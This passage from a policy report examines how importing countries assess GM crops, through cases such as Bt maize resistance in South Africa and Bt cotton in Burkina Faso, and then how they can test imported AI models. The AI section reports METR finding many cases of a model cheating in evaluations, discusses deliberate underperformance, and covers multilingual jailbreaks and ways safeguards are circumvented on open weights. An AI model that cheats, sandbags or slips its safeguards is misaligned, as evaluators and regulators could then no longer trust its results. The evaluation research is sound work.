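Annex III is short and general. Assessors must estimate how likely a harm is, but the annex doesn't explain how to do that for a salmon or an alga. The Parties have argued for years over whether to write more detailed guidance. In the 2020 analysis, both the use of guidance and the wish for more of it varied widely by region. (The columns cover slightly different sets of Parties.)

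| Region | Had used guidance for risk assessment | Needed more guidance on specific topics |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 100% | 21% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 89% | 56% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 86% | 44% |
| Africa | 58% | 97% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 31% | 87% |

The table shows that the regions that use guidance most have the fewest unmet needs. This may be because guidance works, but it is at least as likely that regulators with experience and money find guidance easier to use and have less need for more of it.

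The figures on use also don't show how many governments did their own risk assessments, because governments could report using guidance without saying whether they had conducted an assessment or evaluated one submitted by a company. The two tasks require different knowledge. Knowing how many plots to plant in a field study, for example, is different from being able to recognise a bad study.

An expert group and an online forum wrote one general document, the *Guidance on Risk Assessment of LMOs*. By 2020, 29 Parties were using it, and the share of African Parties using it had risen by 28 percentage points since a 2016 mid-term review. Collectively, the Parties only took note of the guidance, and it met opposition from countries that Lim (2025) calls "biotech-friendly" in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*.

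In 2018, the Parties set up a process for choosing further topics. In 2022, they agreed to develop new voluntary material (Convention on Biological Diversity, foreword to *Decisions of the Tenth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*, 2023). In 2024, six years after setting up the process, they welcomed guidance on one type of organism, one with an engineered gene drive, which makes a modified gene spread through a wild population.

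The decision that welcomed it, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), also invited countries that had used the gene-drive guidance to report how useful it was. Such reports would be better evidence about templates than the Clearing-House ratio. All Parties could also submit topics on which they needed more guidance, with reasons, and a group of experts found that seven topics qualified. It proposed full guidance on four:

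- modified fish
- modified microorganisms
- modified algae
- organisms that carry gene-editing machinery to control pests or diseases

For the other three, it proposed technical notes to supplement existing guidance. One would cover long-term and cumulative effects, another would cover centres of origin and traditional farming, and the last would explain how to turn a country's protection goals into something an assessor can measure.

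Delegates discussed the list in Panama City in October 2025. By Lim's account, many countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe supported new guidance. Egypt and Mexico welcomed all seven topics. Norway and Morocco gave priority to guidance on fish, and India to guidance on microorganisms and algae. Guatemala, which is a centre of origin like Mexico, wanted the note on centres of origin upgraded to full guidance. Several European countries suggested taking on fewer topics at a time to avoid overloading the experts.

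Brazil, New Zealand and Panama opposed further guidance. Brazil feared that a growing number of documents would create non-tariff barriers, meaning rules that hamper trade without taxing it. Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia were ambivalent and called for capacity building instead. Malawi and South Africa both asked for help with protection goals, though Malawi had reservations about new guidance and South Africa also wanted more activity under the Protocol's capacity-building plan.

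Third World Network, the campaign group that published this account, was a participant in the argument. Before the meeting, it had called for precautionary guidance in its *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025). However, the positions the account attributes to each country are specific, and its description of the outcome agrees with the official draft.

Lim answers the objectors that the guidance is voluntary, so no country needs to block others from using it. The growth in African use weakens this reply a little, because it shows that countries short of specialists do adopt voluntary guidance. Once a ministry uses a document as its checklist, a company that wants approval has to answer every item. Whether that hampers trade depends on the alternative, since an exporter may well find one shared list easier than twenty national ones.

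African countries called for training even though 97% of African Parties had said they needed more guidance, perhaps because the questionnaire didn't make them choose between the two. In a negotiation, a government has to consider how the secretariat will spend limited money, and it may think that its few assessors would gain more from practice than from another document. Supporters of guidance proposed a decision that covered both guidance and training. The chair then told the negotiating group to concentrate on guidance because training belonged to a different subsidiary body. This instruction probably made a bargain harder to reach.

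*Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms*, an early draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), would have had the Parties decide to develop additional guidance. The recommendation that the CBD sent on to Yerevan provided for "a maximum of two" new documents. That provision, all seven topics and the expert group that would do the work were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. One country had insisted that it could not support any new guidance, "full stop". The Parties adopted a decision on risk assessment in Yerevan in October 2026, but the CBD's announcement gives no details, so it does not show which side prevailed.

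### When a form helps an assessor

There are good arguments for templates. When reports follow the same six steps, a regulator in Malawi can find Brazil's estimate of likelihood without reading the whole file. One toolkit for 120 countries also costs far less than a separate one for each, and the GEF Independent Evaluation Office credited the common approach with economies of scale. Forms also help inexperienced staff. A new official will at least consider whether the plant could cross with a weed, because the form has a box for it. Without the form, the same official might have accepted the company's report, or refused the product, without considering any specific risk.

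There is little evidence, though, that templates set a minimum quality for risk assessments. If they did, they should help beginners most, but the framework projects did better in experienced countries. That result covers the projects as a whole, so a good form may still have helped some beginners with a particular application.

Suppose ten countries receive the same application for insect-resistant maize and fill in the same form. Their answers about the inserted gene should match, and an assessor who has checked the company's answer loses little by copying it. But answers about wild relatives, local insects and whether farmers save seed should differ between countries. If those match too, officials probably copied them from the dossier. A regional network could make this comparison using reports already in the Clearing-House.

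The wording of a form affects how much an official has to investigate. An official can answer yes to "Has the applicant provided data on harmless insects?" after checking the dossier's table of contents. To answer "Which harmless insects live in our maize fields, and which of them would eat this plant?", the official has to ask an entomologist or a farmer. A form on which an AI developer only has to tick a box saying it has tested its model likewise requires little investigation by the official.

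A well-worded question is of little use if no answer to it could change the decision. Before opening the dossier, the assessor should decide which answers would lead to a refusal or to a condition, such as a minimum distance from wild relatives. This is why South Africa and Malawi's request about protection goals was a good one. Each country has to decide for itself what it wants to protect, but international guidance can show how to turn a goal such as "protect pollinators" into something measurable, such as the number of bees.

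The assessor also needs the time and experience to notice when a form does not fit. As Lim points out, scientists developed the existing methods largely for crops on land. An official using a crop form to assess a modified fish will find questions about pollen and none about rivers. An experienced assessor would put the form aside and start with where the fish could swim, but a beginner with a deadline will probably mark the pollen question "not applicable" and continue filling in the form.

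## How well could importing countries check the developer's own data?

Biosafety regulators get most of their data from the company that wants the approval. They can check a surprising amount of it, sometimes with little more than local caterpillars and fresh maize leaves. Scientists in South Africa and Burkina Faso could run such tests, and they found problems with imported insect-resistant crops early on. Nobody in South Africa acted on the first signs for years, and Burkina Faso's cotton industry planted the crop despite knowing about the defect.

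### What is in a dossier

If farmers will plant a crop, its dossier normally describes the inserted DNA, reports how much of any new protein the plant makes, and compares the plant with its unmodified parent. It also covers possible harm to people who eat the crop and to wildlife that encounters it. If the plant kills insects, the company usually adds a plan to keep those insects from becoming resistant. The company does most of this work itself or pays a laboratory to do it. Assessors can also use published research, other regulators' opinions and data from other countries, which *GEnZ explorer*, a paper on software for comparing farming climates, lists among the usual sources.

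The comparison with the parent plant comes from confined field trials, which are meant to stop pollen and seed from escaping. *Best practices for acceptability of GM crops field trials conclusions* describes the usual design, in which researchers grow the modified plant beside a nearly identical unmodified one and look for differences that the modification caused.

An official who only reads the dossier can spot a missing study or a trial on the wrong insect, but has to trust the measurements. Reanalysing the data can reveal more, but it requires the results for each plot as well as the averages. Suppose yields naturally vary by about 20% from plot to plot, and the company compares four plots of the modified crop with four of the ordinary one. The uncertainty in the difference is then about 14%, so the trial would usually miss a real difference of 15%. With 40 plots of each, the uncertainty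 falls to about 4.5%, and the trial would usually detect that difference. A statistician can work this out in an afternoon from the raw data, but not from the phrase "no significant difference" alone.

Some claims need new measurements. The table gives a check for each of five typical claims that could prove the company wrong.

| Claim in the dossier | A check that could contradict it | What the regulator needs |
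|---|---|---|
| The inserted DNA is as described | Laboratory analysis of the seed | A molecular biology laboratory and a reference sample |
| The plant grows like its unmodified parent | Reanalysis of the company's trials | Plot-level data and a statistician |
| It also does so in local conditions | A confined field trial | A secure site, seed and at least one season |
| The plant kills the local pest | A feeding test on local larvae | Insects, leaves and somewhere to rear them |
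| Farmers will follow the resistance plan | Visits to farms after approval | A list of buyers, staff and transport |

The DNA analysis needs the most specialised equipment, and a country has the least reason to repeat it. The feeding test and the farm visits are cheaper, and nobody abroad can do them for the country.

### Confidential data and licensed seed

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a regulator can ask a company to justify keeping information confidential. It may reject the claim, but must first consult the company and allow an internal review. In principle, the regulator can still see confidential data, but it is hidden from everyone else, including university scientists who might have noticed a mistake. This is a bigger loss for a small country, whose regulator may employ no entomologist and would normally consult an outside one.

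Licence terms have also restricted research on the seed itself. American farmers who bought patented seed had to sign agreements that barred research without the company's permission. In February 2009, 26 maize entomologists told the US Environmental Protection Agency that such terms prevented independent research on important questions about the crops. They withheld their names because their work depended on the companies' cooperation. Later that year, the American seed industry drew up principles for allowing public scientists to study seed already on sale.

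Before approval, an importing country can refuse to process an application until the company provides seed, a reference sample and permission to publish the results. After approval, the country has less to bargain with. Researchers in South Africa could evidently still get some seed, though, because several of the studies described below used hybrids that were on the market.

### Using trial results from another country

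Requiring every country to repeat every field trial would be expensive, and many of the repeats would add no new information. Countries can instead use trial results from another country with similar growing conditions, an approach called data transportability. *Transportability of confined field trial data for environmental risk assessment* (Garcia-Alonso, Hendley and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a formal framework.

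The argument depends on the purpose of the trials, which is to reveal unintended changes in the plant, such as longer seed dormancy that could make the crop a weed. They do not have to predict yields in each district. If well-run trials in several similar climates find no such change, a trial in another similar climate is unlikely to find one. Vesprini, Maggi and colleagues (2020) went further in *Transportability of Conclusions From Confined Field Trials*, arguing that regulators could carry over the general conclusions of a comparison as well as the individual data. Their example was a virus-resistant bean from Brazil.

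Regulators have been slow to agree. Nakai, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing*, complained that the approach was still not widely used ten years after its introduction. Employees of Monsanto, Bayer or the industry association CropLife helped write each of these papers, and their employers would save money if regulators accepted the idea. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and employees of regulators or of a Kenyan university also took part. But a ministry considering the approach should ask its own ecologists under what conditions the reasoning fails.

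*Transportability of confined field trial data from cultivation to import countries*, which supports reusing trial data from other countries, accepts that local trials may be necessary if the crop tends to become a weed or has wild relatives in the importing country that it can breed with. Two places can also have the same rainfall and soil but different insects. The case for transportability is based on comparing a plant with its parent, so it doesn't support assuming that a toxin will work equally well on a different pest. Farmers elsewhere had already grown one insect-resistant maize for years, but a team that included two Monsanto employees still tested it in a confined trial in Kenya on both of the main local stem borers (Tefera, Mugo and colleagues, 2016, *Resistance of Bt-maize (MON810) against the stem borers Busseola fusca*).

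Argentina shows how a regulator can use foreign data without depending on them. According to *Update of Argentina's Regulatory Policies on the Environmental Risk Assessment*, its biotechnology commission at first required local trials and treated foreign ones as supporting evidence. Later it let foreign trials replace some local ones if the climate and soil resembled those of Argentina's growing areas. By then its assessors had years of local results and could recognise an unusual foreign trial. Argentina also grows modified crops on a very large scale, so it received a steady flow of applications, and companies had a strong commercial reason to answer its questions. A small country that accepts foreign trials from the start also saves the cost of local trials, but it never acquires local results to compare the foreign ones with.

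Argentina's regulators and companies also work closely together. Staff of the agriculture ministry and the food safety agency co-wrote the Vesprini paper with people from Bayer and Corteva, another seed company. Such contact probably improves the regulators' technical knowledge, but it also leaves the country with fewer experts who have no tie to an applicant.

### Insect-resistant maize in South Africa

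South Africa also had experience, with its own maize entomologists and an independent scientific committee to review applications. In 1997 it became the first African country to approve insect-resistant maize for commercial planting. The Cartagena Protocol did not yet exist, so this was a national decision. The maize, called MON810, makes Cry1Ab, a protein that kills certain caterpillars. The protein comes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, so such crops are called Bt crops.

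MON810's developer was targeting two North American pests, but the main ones in South Africa are the spotted stem borer and the African stem borer, *Busseola fusca*. Local scientists tested both between 1994 and 1997 by placing larvae on several kinds of Bt maize in greenhouses and fields. *Evaluation of Bt.-Transgenic maize for resistance to the stem borers Busseola fusca* reports that MON810 performed best and that *B. fusca* was the less susceptible of the two pests. The crop worked at first, and van den Berg (2010), in *Bt-Resistant Target Pests*, notes that farmers who adopted it earned more, despite paying more for the seed.

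The tests did not establish how long the Bt maize would keep working. South Africa relied on a high dose/refuge strategy, in which farmers plant a patch of ordinary maize near the Bt maize. Susceptible moths from this refuge greatly outnumber the resistant moths from the Bt field and mate with them. The offspring carry one copy of the resistance gene, and the Bt maize is supposed to contain enough toxin to kill them too.

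This works only if resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two resistant copies of the gene to survive on Bt maize. Suppose one in a thousand copies of the gene in the borer population is resistant. About one insect in a million then has two resistant copies, and about one in 500 has a single one. If resistance were dominant, the insects with a single resistant copy would survive too, and there would be about 2,000 times as many survivors.

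The most important question about the plan was therefore whether the dose was high enough, and South Africa apparently never got an answer. Bouwer, who served on both the advisory committee and the council that decides on applications, discusses this in *A Framework for Effective Bt Maize IRM Programs* (2020). The usual standard for a high dose is at least 25 times the toxin level that kills 99% of susceptible larvae. Bouwer knew of no pre-approval data showing that MON810 came near this for South African *B. fusca*. In his experience, companies usually submitted generic resistance plans written for pests that do not live in South Africa, and resistance was often an afterthought in the dossier.

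Local field trials in 1996–97 pointed the other way, with up to 2% of *B. fusca* larvae surviving on MON810. A dose that leaves 2% alive is lower than the dose that kills 99%, let alone 25 times that dose. Field trials are less controlled than laboratory assays, and the larvae may have found parts of the plant with less toxin, but an assessor who compared the two figures would have had good reason to question the plan.

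Planting began in 1998. *Pest resistance to Cry1Ab Bt maize* (Van den Berg, Hilbeck and Bøhn, 2013) found that significant numbers of borers survived on the maize in the first season, and that confirming resistance took another seven years. According to van den Berg, the early survivors caused no measurable loss of yield and nobody raised the alarm. Farmers had also stopped inspecting their fields because they assumed the technology worked. In 1998, only 7.7% of farmers growing MON810 planted the legally required refuge.

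Severe damage began in the 2004–05 season. For *First report of field resistance by the stem borer, Busseola fusca* (2007), van Rensburg collected larvae from a Bt field and an ordinary field, and fed their offspring on both kinds of maize. On Bt maize, few of the offspring from the ordinary field survived beyond eight days, while many of those from the Bt field survived the full three weeks. *Resistance to Bt Maize in Busseola fusca*, by Kruger, van Rensburg and van den Berg, reports that borers from a second area, Vaalharts, about 50 kilometres away, could also live on Bt maize. By 2012 there were resistant populations throughout the maize region.

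Progress was slow partly because South Africa had no reliable baseline record of how susceptible its borers were to Bt maize before anyone planted it. When the damage was first reported, people could not agree whether the insects had changed or had always varied that much. Collecting and testing larvae from a dozen districts in 1997 would have been cheap, but no one could do it afterwards, at least in areas where Bt maize was already common.

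In *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca* (2013), Campagne, Kruger and colleagues finally tested the assumption behind the refuges. They crossed resistant moths from Vaalharts with susceptible ones from Kenya and raised the larvae on cut maize stems.

| Parents | Survival on Bt maize | Survival on ordinary maize |
|---|---|---|
| Both susceptible | 0% | 24% |
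| One resistant, one susceptible | 38% | 13% |
| Both resistant | 25% | 26% |

Larvae with one resistant parent survived on Bt maize at least as well as those with two, so resistance was dominant. The experiment was small, with only two of the 11 mixed pairs producing enough eggs, and the Kenyan and South African moths may have differed in other ways. But under the high-dose standard at least 95% of the mixed offspring should have died, and far fewer did. Campagne and colleagues cite simple models in which a refuge would have to cover about 55% of the land to delay this kind of resistance for ten years. South African farmers could choose between a 5% refuge without insecticide and a 20% refuge with it, and nearly all chose 5%. Better compliance would probably only have delayed the resistance, though many people blamed farmers for it because so few had planted refuges.

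The case was first a failure of risk assessment, because the authorities accepted a plan whose central assumption nobody had checked on the local pest. Poor monitoring then let the problem spread. In fairness to the assessors of 1997, this was one of the first Bt crops anywhere, and most known resistance at the time came from laboratory strains in which it was recessive. Bouwer also credits the company with informing the regulator as early as 2007, training farmers and spraying badly damaged fields. Full compliance with the refuge rules had reached 75% by 2013–14. But as far as he knew, the company never tested the suspect insects for resistance, and outside researchers had to.

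From 2011, farmers switched to a replacement that repeated part of the mistake. This maize, MON89034, had two toxins, on the theory that an insect resistant to one would still die from the other. Strydom, Erasmus and colleagues (2024), in *Incipient resistance of the African maize stemborer, Busseola fusca*, fed each toxin separately to larvae from nine places. One toxin, Cry1A.105, did not kill a significant number of *B. fusca* larvae from any population, including one known to be susceptible, so the maize had only ever had one working toxin against this pest. Three populations have now become resistant to that toxin, with 75% to 91% of their larvae surviving a week on the leaves.

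Several of the authors work for Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, so company scientists were publishing bad news about their employer's product, 13 years after the maize went on sale. A feeding test on local larvae before 2011 would very likely have given the same result for Cry1A.105. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops*, a 2026 review, cautions that resistant larvae in a laboratory do not prove that the crop has failed in the field, which somebody has to verify locally.

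### Insect-resistant cotton in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso had a different problem, because the crop did kill the pest. The country's cotton sold at a premium for its long fibres, but bollworms were destroying much of the harvest. In 2003, Burkina Faso's researchers began testing Monsanto's American Bt cotton, which resisted the bollworms but had short fibres. Monsanto agreed to breed the Bt genes into Burkinabè varieties. *How Monsanto's GM cotton sowed trouble in Africa* (Bavier, 2017), a Reuters investigation, draws on confidential documents and more than three dozen interviews to reconstruct what followed.

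Breeders move a gene into a local variety by crossing it with a foreign plant that carries the gene, then repeatedly crossing the offspring with the local variety. Each backcross halves the foreign parent's share of the genes. After two, the plant is on average 87.5% local, and after six it is just over 99%. Two Burkinabè scientists told Bavier that Monsanto had stopped after two backcrosses. Jane Dever, a cotton breeder in Texas, estimated that three more would have delayed the launch by at least a year.

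The national agricultural research institute, INERA, tested the new varieties itself in 2006 and 2008, before the commercial launch, and found their fibres between 0.88 and 2.41 millimetres shorter than those of ordinary Burkinabè cotton. In 2012, a director of Sofitex, the largest cotton company, told the French newsletter Inf'OGM that Monsanto, INERA and the cotton companies had all noticed this defect very early.

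They went ahead anyway. The current head of Sofitex said that Monsanto had promised to fix the fibre before the full launch, but Bavier could not confirm this and Monsanto did not answer when asked. By 2014, Bt cotton covered almost three quarters of the country's cotton land. The share of the crop that met the standard for medium to long fibre fell from more than 90% before Bt cotton was introduced to 21% in 2010–11. The cotton lost its premium price, and the industry dropped the Bt varieties in 2016.

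Dawn's *How Monsanto's GM cotton sowed trouble in Africa* quotes Monsanto as replying that factors such as the environment could explain the decline. That is hard to reconcile with the following season, when the country returned to ordinary seed and 98.8% of the crop met the old standard. Weather might have helped in a single year, but INERA had seen the same gap before the launch.

The losses fell mainly on the cotton companies. *Impacts du coton-Bt sur les bilans financiers des sociétés cotonnières* (Fok, 2016) compared 2008 to 2013 with an estimate of what would have happened without Bt cotton. Farmers as a group gained, though barely enough to justify the more expensive seed, while the companies' modest gains became losses as the world price fell. The cotton industry put its losses at about $85 million over five seasons. It had a reason to choose a high figure because it was in a financial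 dispute with Monsanto at the time, but another estimate was close, at $76 million. Some farmers later asked for Bt seed to be brought back.

This was a failure of commercial judgement. A biosafety regulator looks for harm to the environment and to health, and fibre length affects neither. Sudan faced a similar choice and knowingly planted foreign Bt varieties with poorer fibre, expecting the larger harvest to make up for the lower price. An expert at its agriculture ministry told Bavier that the choice had paid off so far. Burkina Faso had more to lose because its whole cotton trade depended on quality. In *Why Africa's biggest adopter of GM crops changed its mind*, Dowd-Uribe and Schnurr blame a focus on pest resistance at the expense of other traits.

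Gakpo (2021), a journalist who supports the technology, objects in his reply, *Why do academics in the Global North focus on Burkina Faso's problems*, that scholars keep using the country as a warning against biotechnology in Africa. He has a point, since Dever and other geneticists blame hurried breeding and not the Bt gene. But the case is still a warning that relevant evidence can fail to change a decision. INERA's measurements contradicted the hopes for the new varieties, yet the assessment fell short of this report's standard for being meaningful at the last step alone, because the measurements did not change the decision.

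### Does it matter who pays for the data?

Monsanto paid INERA about $350,000 a year for its work on the cotton. According to The Conversation's *How power shaped the success story of genetically modified cotton*, which summarises a study based on more than 250 interviews, the contract gave Monsanto ultimate control over the findings of the evaluation studies. Those studies reported average yields and incomes, which supporters publicised, but paid little attention to the many farmers who lost money. People who raised concerns said they were ignored or dismissed. Monsanto also collected royalties per hectare, whatever the harvest, based on an assumed yield gain of 30% that the crop never achieved.

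One of that study's two researchers, Brian Dowd-Uribe, is also a source for the Reuters report and co-wrote the article on why the country changed its mind, so these accounts are not fully independent. The fibre measurements do not depend on him. INERA found the defect while taking Monsanto's money, so the funding seems to have influenced which results people heard about more than what the scientists measured.

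Larger surveys find a link between company ties and favourable results, but disagree on which ties matter. Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 articles on the health and nutritional effects of modified products. Articles with an author employed by industry were much more likely to favour the product, while industry funding alone made no significant difference. Guillemaud and colleagues (2016) examined 672 articles on how well Bt crops work and how long they stay effective. About 40% had a conflict of interest, and their conclusions favoured the company 50% more often than those of the other articles.

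Critics of this kind of study rightly point out that a correlation doesn't prove bias. A company drops its worst products before anyone writes a paper about them, so its scientists mostly study products that work. Company and university scientists may also ask different questions. Still, a regulator can take the pattern into account without knowing its cause. It can ask for the company's unpublished studies and repeat the one or two tests on which the decision depends.

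A stronger defence of company data is that developers also pay for most of the safety research on medicines and pesticides, where governments have much more experience. Few people would want taxpayers to fund every drug trial. US drug regulators can reanalyse individual patients' data and inspect the clinics that collected it. They learned to do this partly from cases like that of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory that federal inspectors in the 1970s found had faked safety studies for drugs and pesticides. The government then introduced binding rules on laboratory record-keeping.

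The same arrangement exists for MON810 in Europe. *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report* describes how the company itself collected two species of corn borer in north-eastern Spain, where MON810 makes up about 60% of the maize, and tested the larvae against the toxin. Some came from fields near a site of unexpected damage two years earlier. The company's approved plan requires this monitoring, and European scientists check the work. Long-term monitoring has found no sign of resistance in the field. The European insects are different species from South Africa's, so the monitoring may not be the reason, but Europe at least looked for resistance, while South Africa relied mainly on complaints from farmers, who were told in their contracts to report damage to the company.

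Who pays for the tests matters less than whether the regulator can demand particular tests, see the raw results and act on them. Scientific skill alone isn't enough. Brazil has plenty of crop scientists, but the fall armyworm there became resistant to most Bt maize within three years of its release. When the same pest became resistant to a Bt maize in Puerto Rico, the maize came off the market. In South Africa, farmers were still planting MON810, a Bt maize, in 2013 in places with high levels of confirmed resistance.

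In 2008, Burkina Faso's government tried to protect itself by adding liability terms to its agreement with Monsanto. The cotton industry wanted the company to pay compensation if anything went wrong. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable that Bavier cites, the US ambassador raised the matter with the prime minister, who had the order rewritten to suit Monsanto. The new text referred disputes to the courts and regulators, to be settled in good faith. Monsanto paid nearly $3 million over fibre quality in the first two seasons, according to a cotton industry memo. After that, the cotton companies' main leverage was the royalties they had not yet paid. They withheld these, and in the final settlement they kept about $19 million of them and gave up their claim for the rest of their losses.

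## What can tests from outside reveal about an AI model?

A country can question an imported AI model to find out how well the model works in a local language and whether it suits a particular public service. Such tests are much better at exposing failures than at showing that a model has none. They reveal little about rare dangerous abilities and nothing about whether the developer protects its models from theft.

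### Four levels of access

What an evaluator can learn depends partly on how much of the model and its developer they can see.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Questions this helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Send requests to the product and read the answers | Does it do this job well, and does it refuse what it should? |
| Queries with safeguards adjusted | Do the same with some of the developer's protections switched off | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
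| Downloaded weights | Run, retrain and inspect the model on the evaluator's own machines | How easily do the safeguards come off, and why does the model fail? |
| Full internal access | Also see training records and unpublished tests, and interview staff | Are the developer's claims about training and security true? |

The second level matters because an online chatbot usually has two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block some questions and answers. A tester who sees only the final answer often can't tell which layer worked or failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the frontier labs' industry body, reports emerging evidence that safety gets worse in languages other than English. Nobody yet knows whether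 the models, the classifiers or both are responsible, according to the brief, which recommends testing them separately. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer has to agree to separate testing.

A country can test downloaded weights without such an agreement. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cautioned in its 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well they resist cleverly worded requests. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about what a determined criminal could do with the same weights.

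Access to a model's weights can also help explain why it fails. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that open models often answered harmful requests in languages with little training data, even though harmful and harmless requests produced distinguishable patterns inside the models. A black-box tester would have seen only the missing refusals and might have concluded that the models did not understand the requests. A developer needs to know the cause to repair the model, but the refusal rate is usually enough for a ministry deciding whether to buy it.

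*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for deeper access because auditors with the weights can attack a model more effectively, retrain it and study its workings. The paper also argues that auditors need "outside-the-box" access to information such as the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results.

Later work mostly supports them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most outside assessments still use public information and public products. They consider such assessments valuable but insufficient. Outsiders rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a withheld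 result by querying a chatbot.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives an example of what deeper access adds. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release and could examine its reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. An automated review of these notes helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading, but those answers were still the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible for anyone.

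Black-box access may still be useful to a health ministry even if it cannot support a rigorous audit of a frontier lab. The ministry has a narrower question to answer, and for many such questions the size and realism of the test matter more than access to the weights.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

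(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests, all without a harmful answer | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% | 39,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that answers a thousand test questions without failing could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses, though the true number may well be far lower. Whether 3,000 failures would be tolerable depends on the harm they cause, since a rude reply is less serious than a wrong dose of insulin.

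A small test can justify refusing a tool more easily than approving it, which suits an assessor whose job includes contradicting the developer. In the first section's example, a ministry's nurses put 200 real instructions through a translation tool. If they find ten dangerous errors, the true rate is probably between 2.7% and 9%. That range is wide, but even its lower end would be a good reason not to buy the tool. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 patients in every thousand.

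The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Testers sometimes take 50 questions and reword each 20 times. If the model tends to treat all versions of a question alike, the testers learn little more than they would from 50 tests, and the limit is closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. A model that correctly answers a thousand well-spelled questions in formal Swahili may still fail often with teenagers who mix Swahili with English slang. Adding more formal questions would not reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on formal questions. The best remedy is to draw test cases at random from real requests, with personal details removed. A ministry that already runs a service can do this more easily than a foreign developer.

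Even a realistic sample of ordinary use reveals little about the risk from people trying to cause harm, because they can keep trying. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Red-team tests are better suited to this problem, although they show that a failure exists without showing how common it is.

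### Safety in local languages

Importing countries would gain the most from testing models in their own languages, because developers publish little about how models perform in those languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Only four reported any multilingual safety tests, and 35% named no multilingual test set.

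Claims that a model has passed tests in a dozen languages can also be weaker evidence than they appear. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French. Checking each language separately, it found that some test questions described as local had been machine-translated from English. One dataset used the same process to translate policy documents into both Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili translations scored about 93 for quality, but the Hausa ones scored about 66, below the dataset's own standard for acceptance. Neither African language had any self-harm or sexual-content material written by native speakers.

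*The State and Fate* and Onuoha's audit describe the tests rather than the models. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) covered the models and described a large gap in ability and safety between a few dominant languages and many others. Newer results suggest the gap is now small for the best commercial models but still large for many models that a country could download.

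*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios set in countries where these languages are spoken, with two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. Another AI model then scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 100 on how they handled risk and on language quality.

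| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open weights) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open weights) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is two points for the best model and 44 for the worst. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, made by the same company as the top-scoring model, so its scores may be biased in that model's favour, although people checked a sample of them. The bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between the first and last rows. The results are awkward for a small country because the models it can inspect most fully and run most cheaply did worst in its languages.

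A smaller experiment supports this. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.9%, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The rates for individual languages are less certain. A second AI model did all the scoring, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, for example.

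Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower bound, because machine translation loses the slang and local references that a real user would include. The evidence on this is mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers up to 59 languages, added local references to translated requests and found that most leading models then gave fewer harmful answers. But changing a few references differs from having a local person write the request. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested models that are now outdated. They found that translation alone rarely defeated the safeguards, but native speakers who adapted the conversation found more failures than automated tests did.

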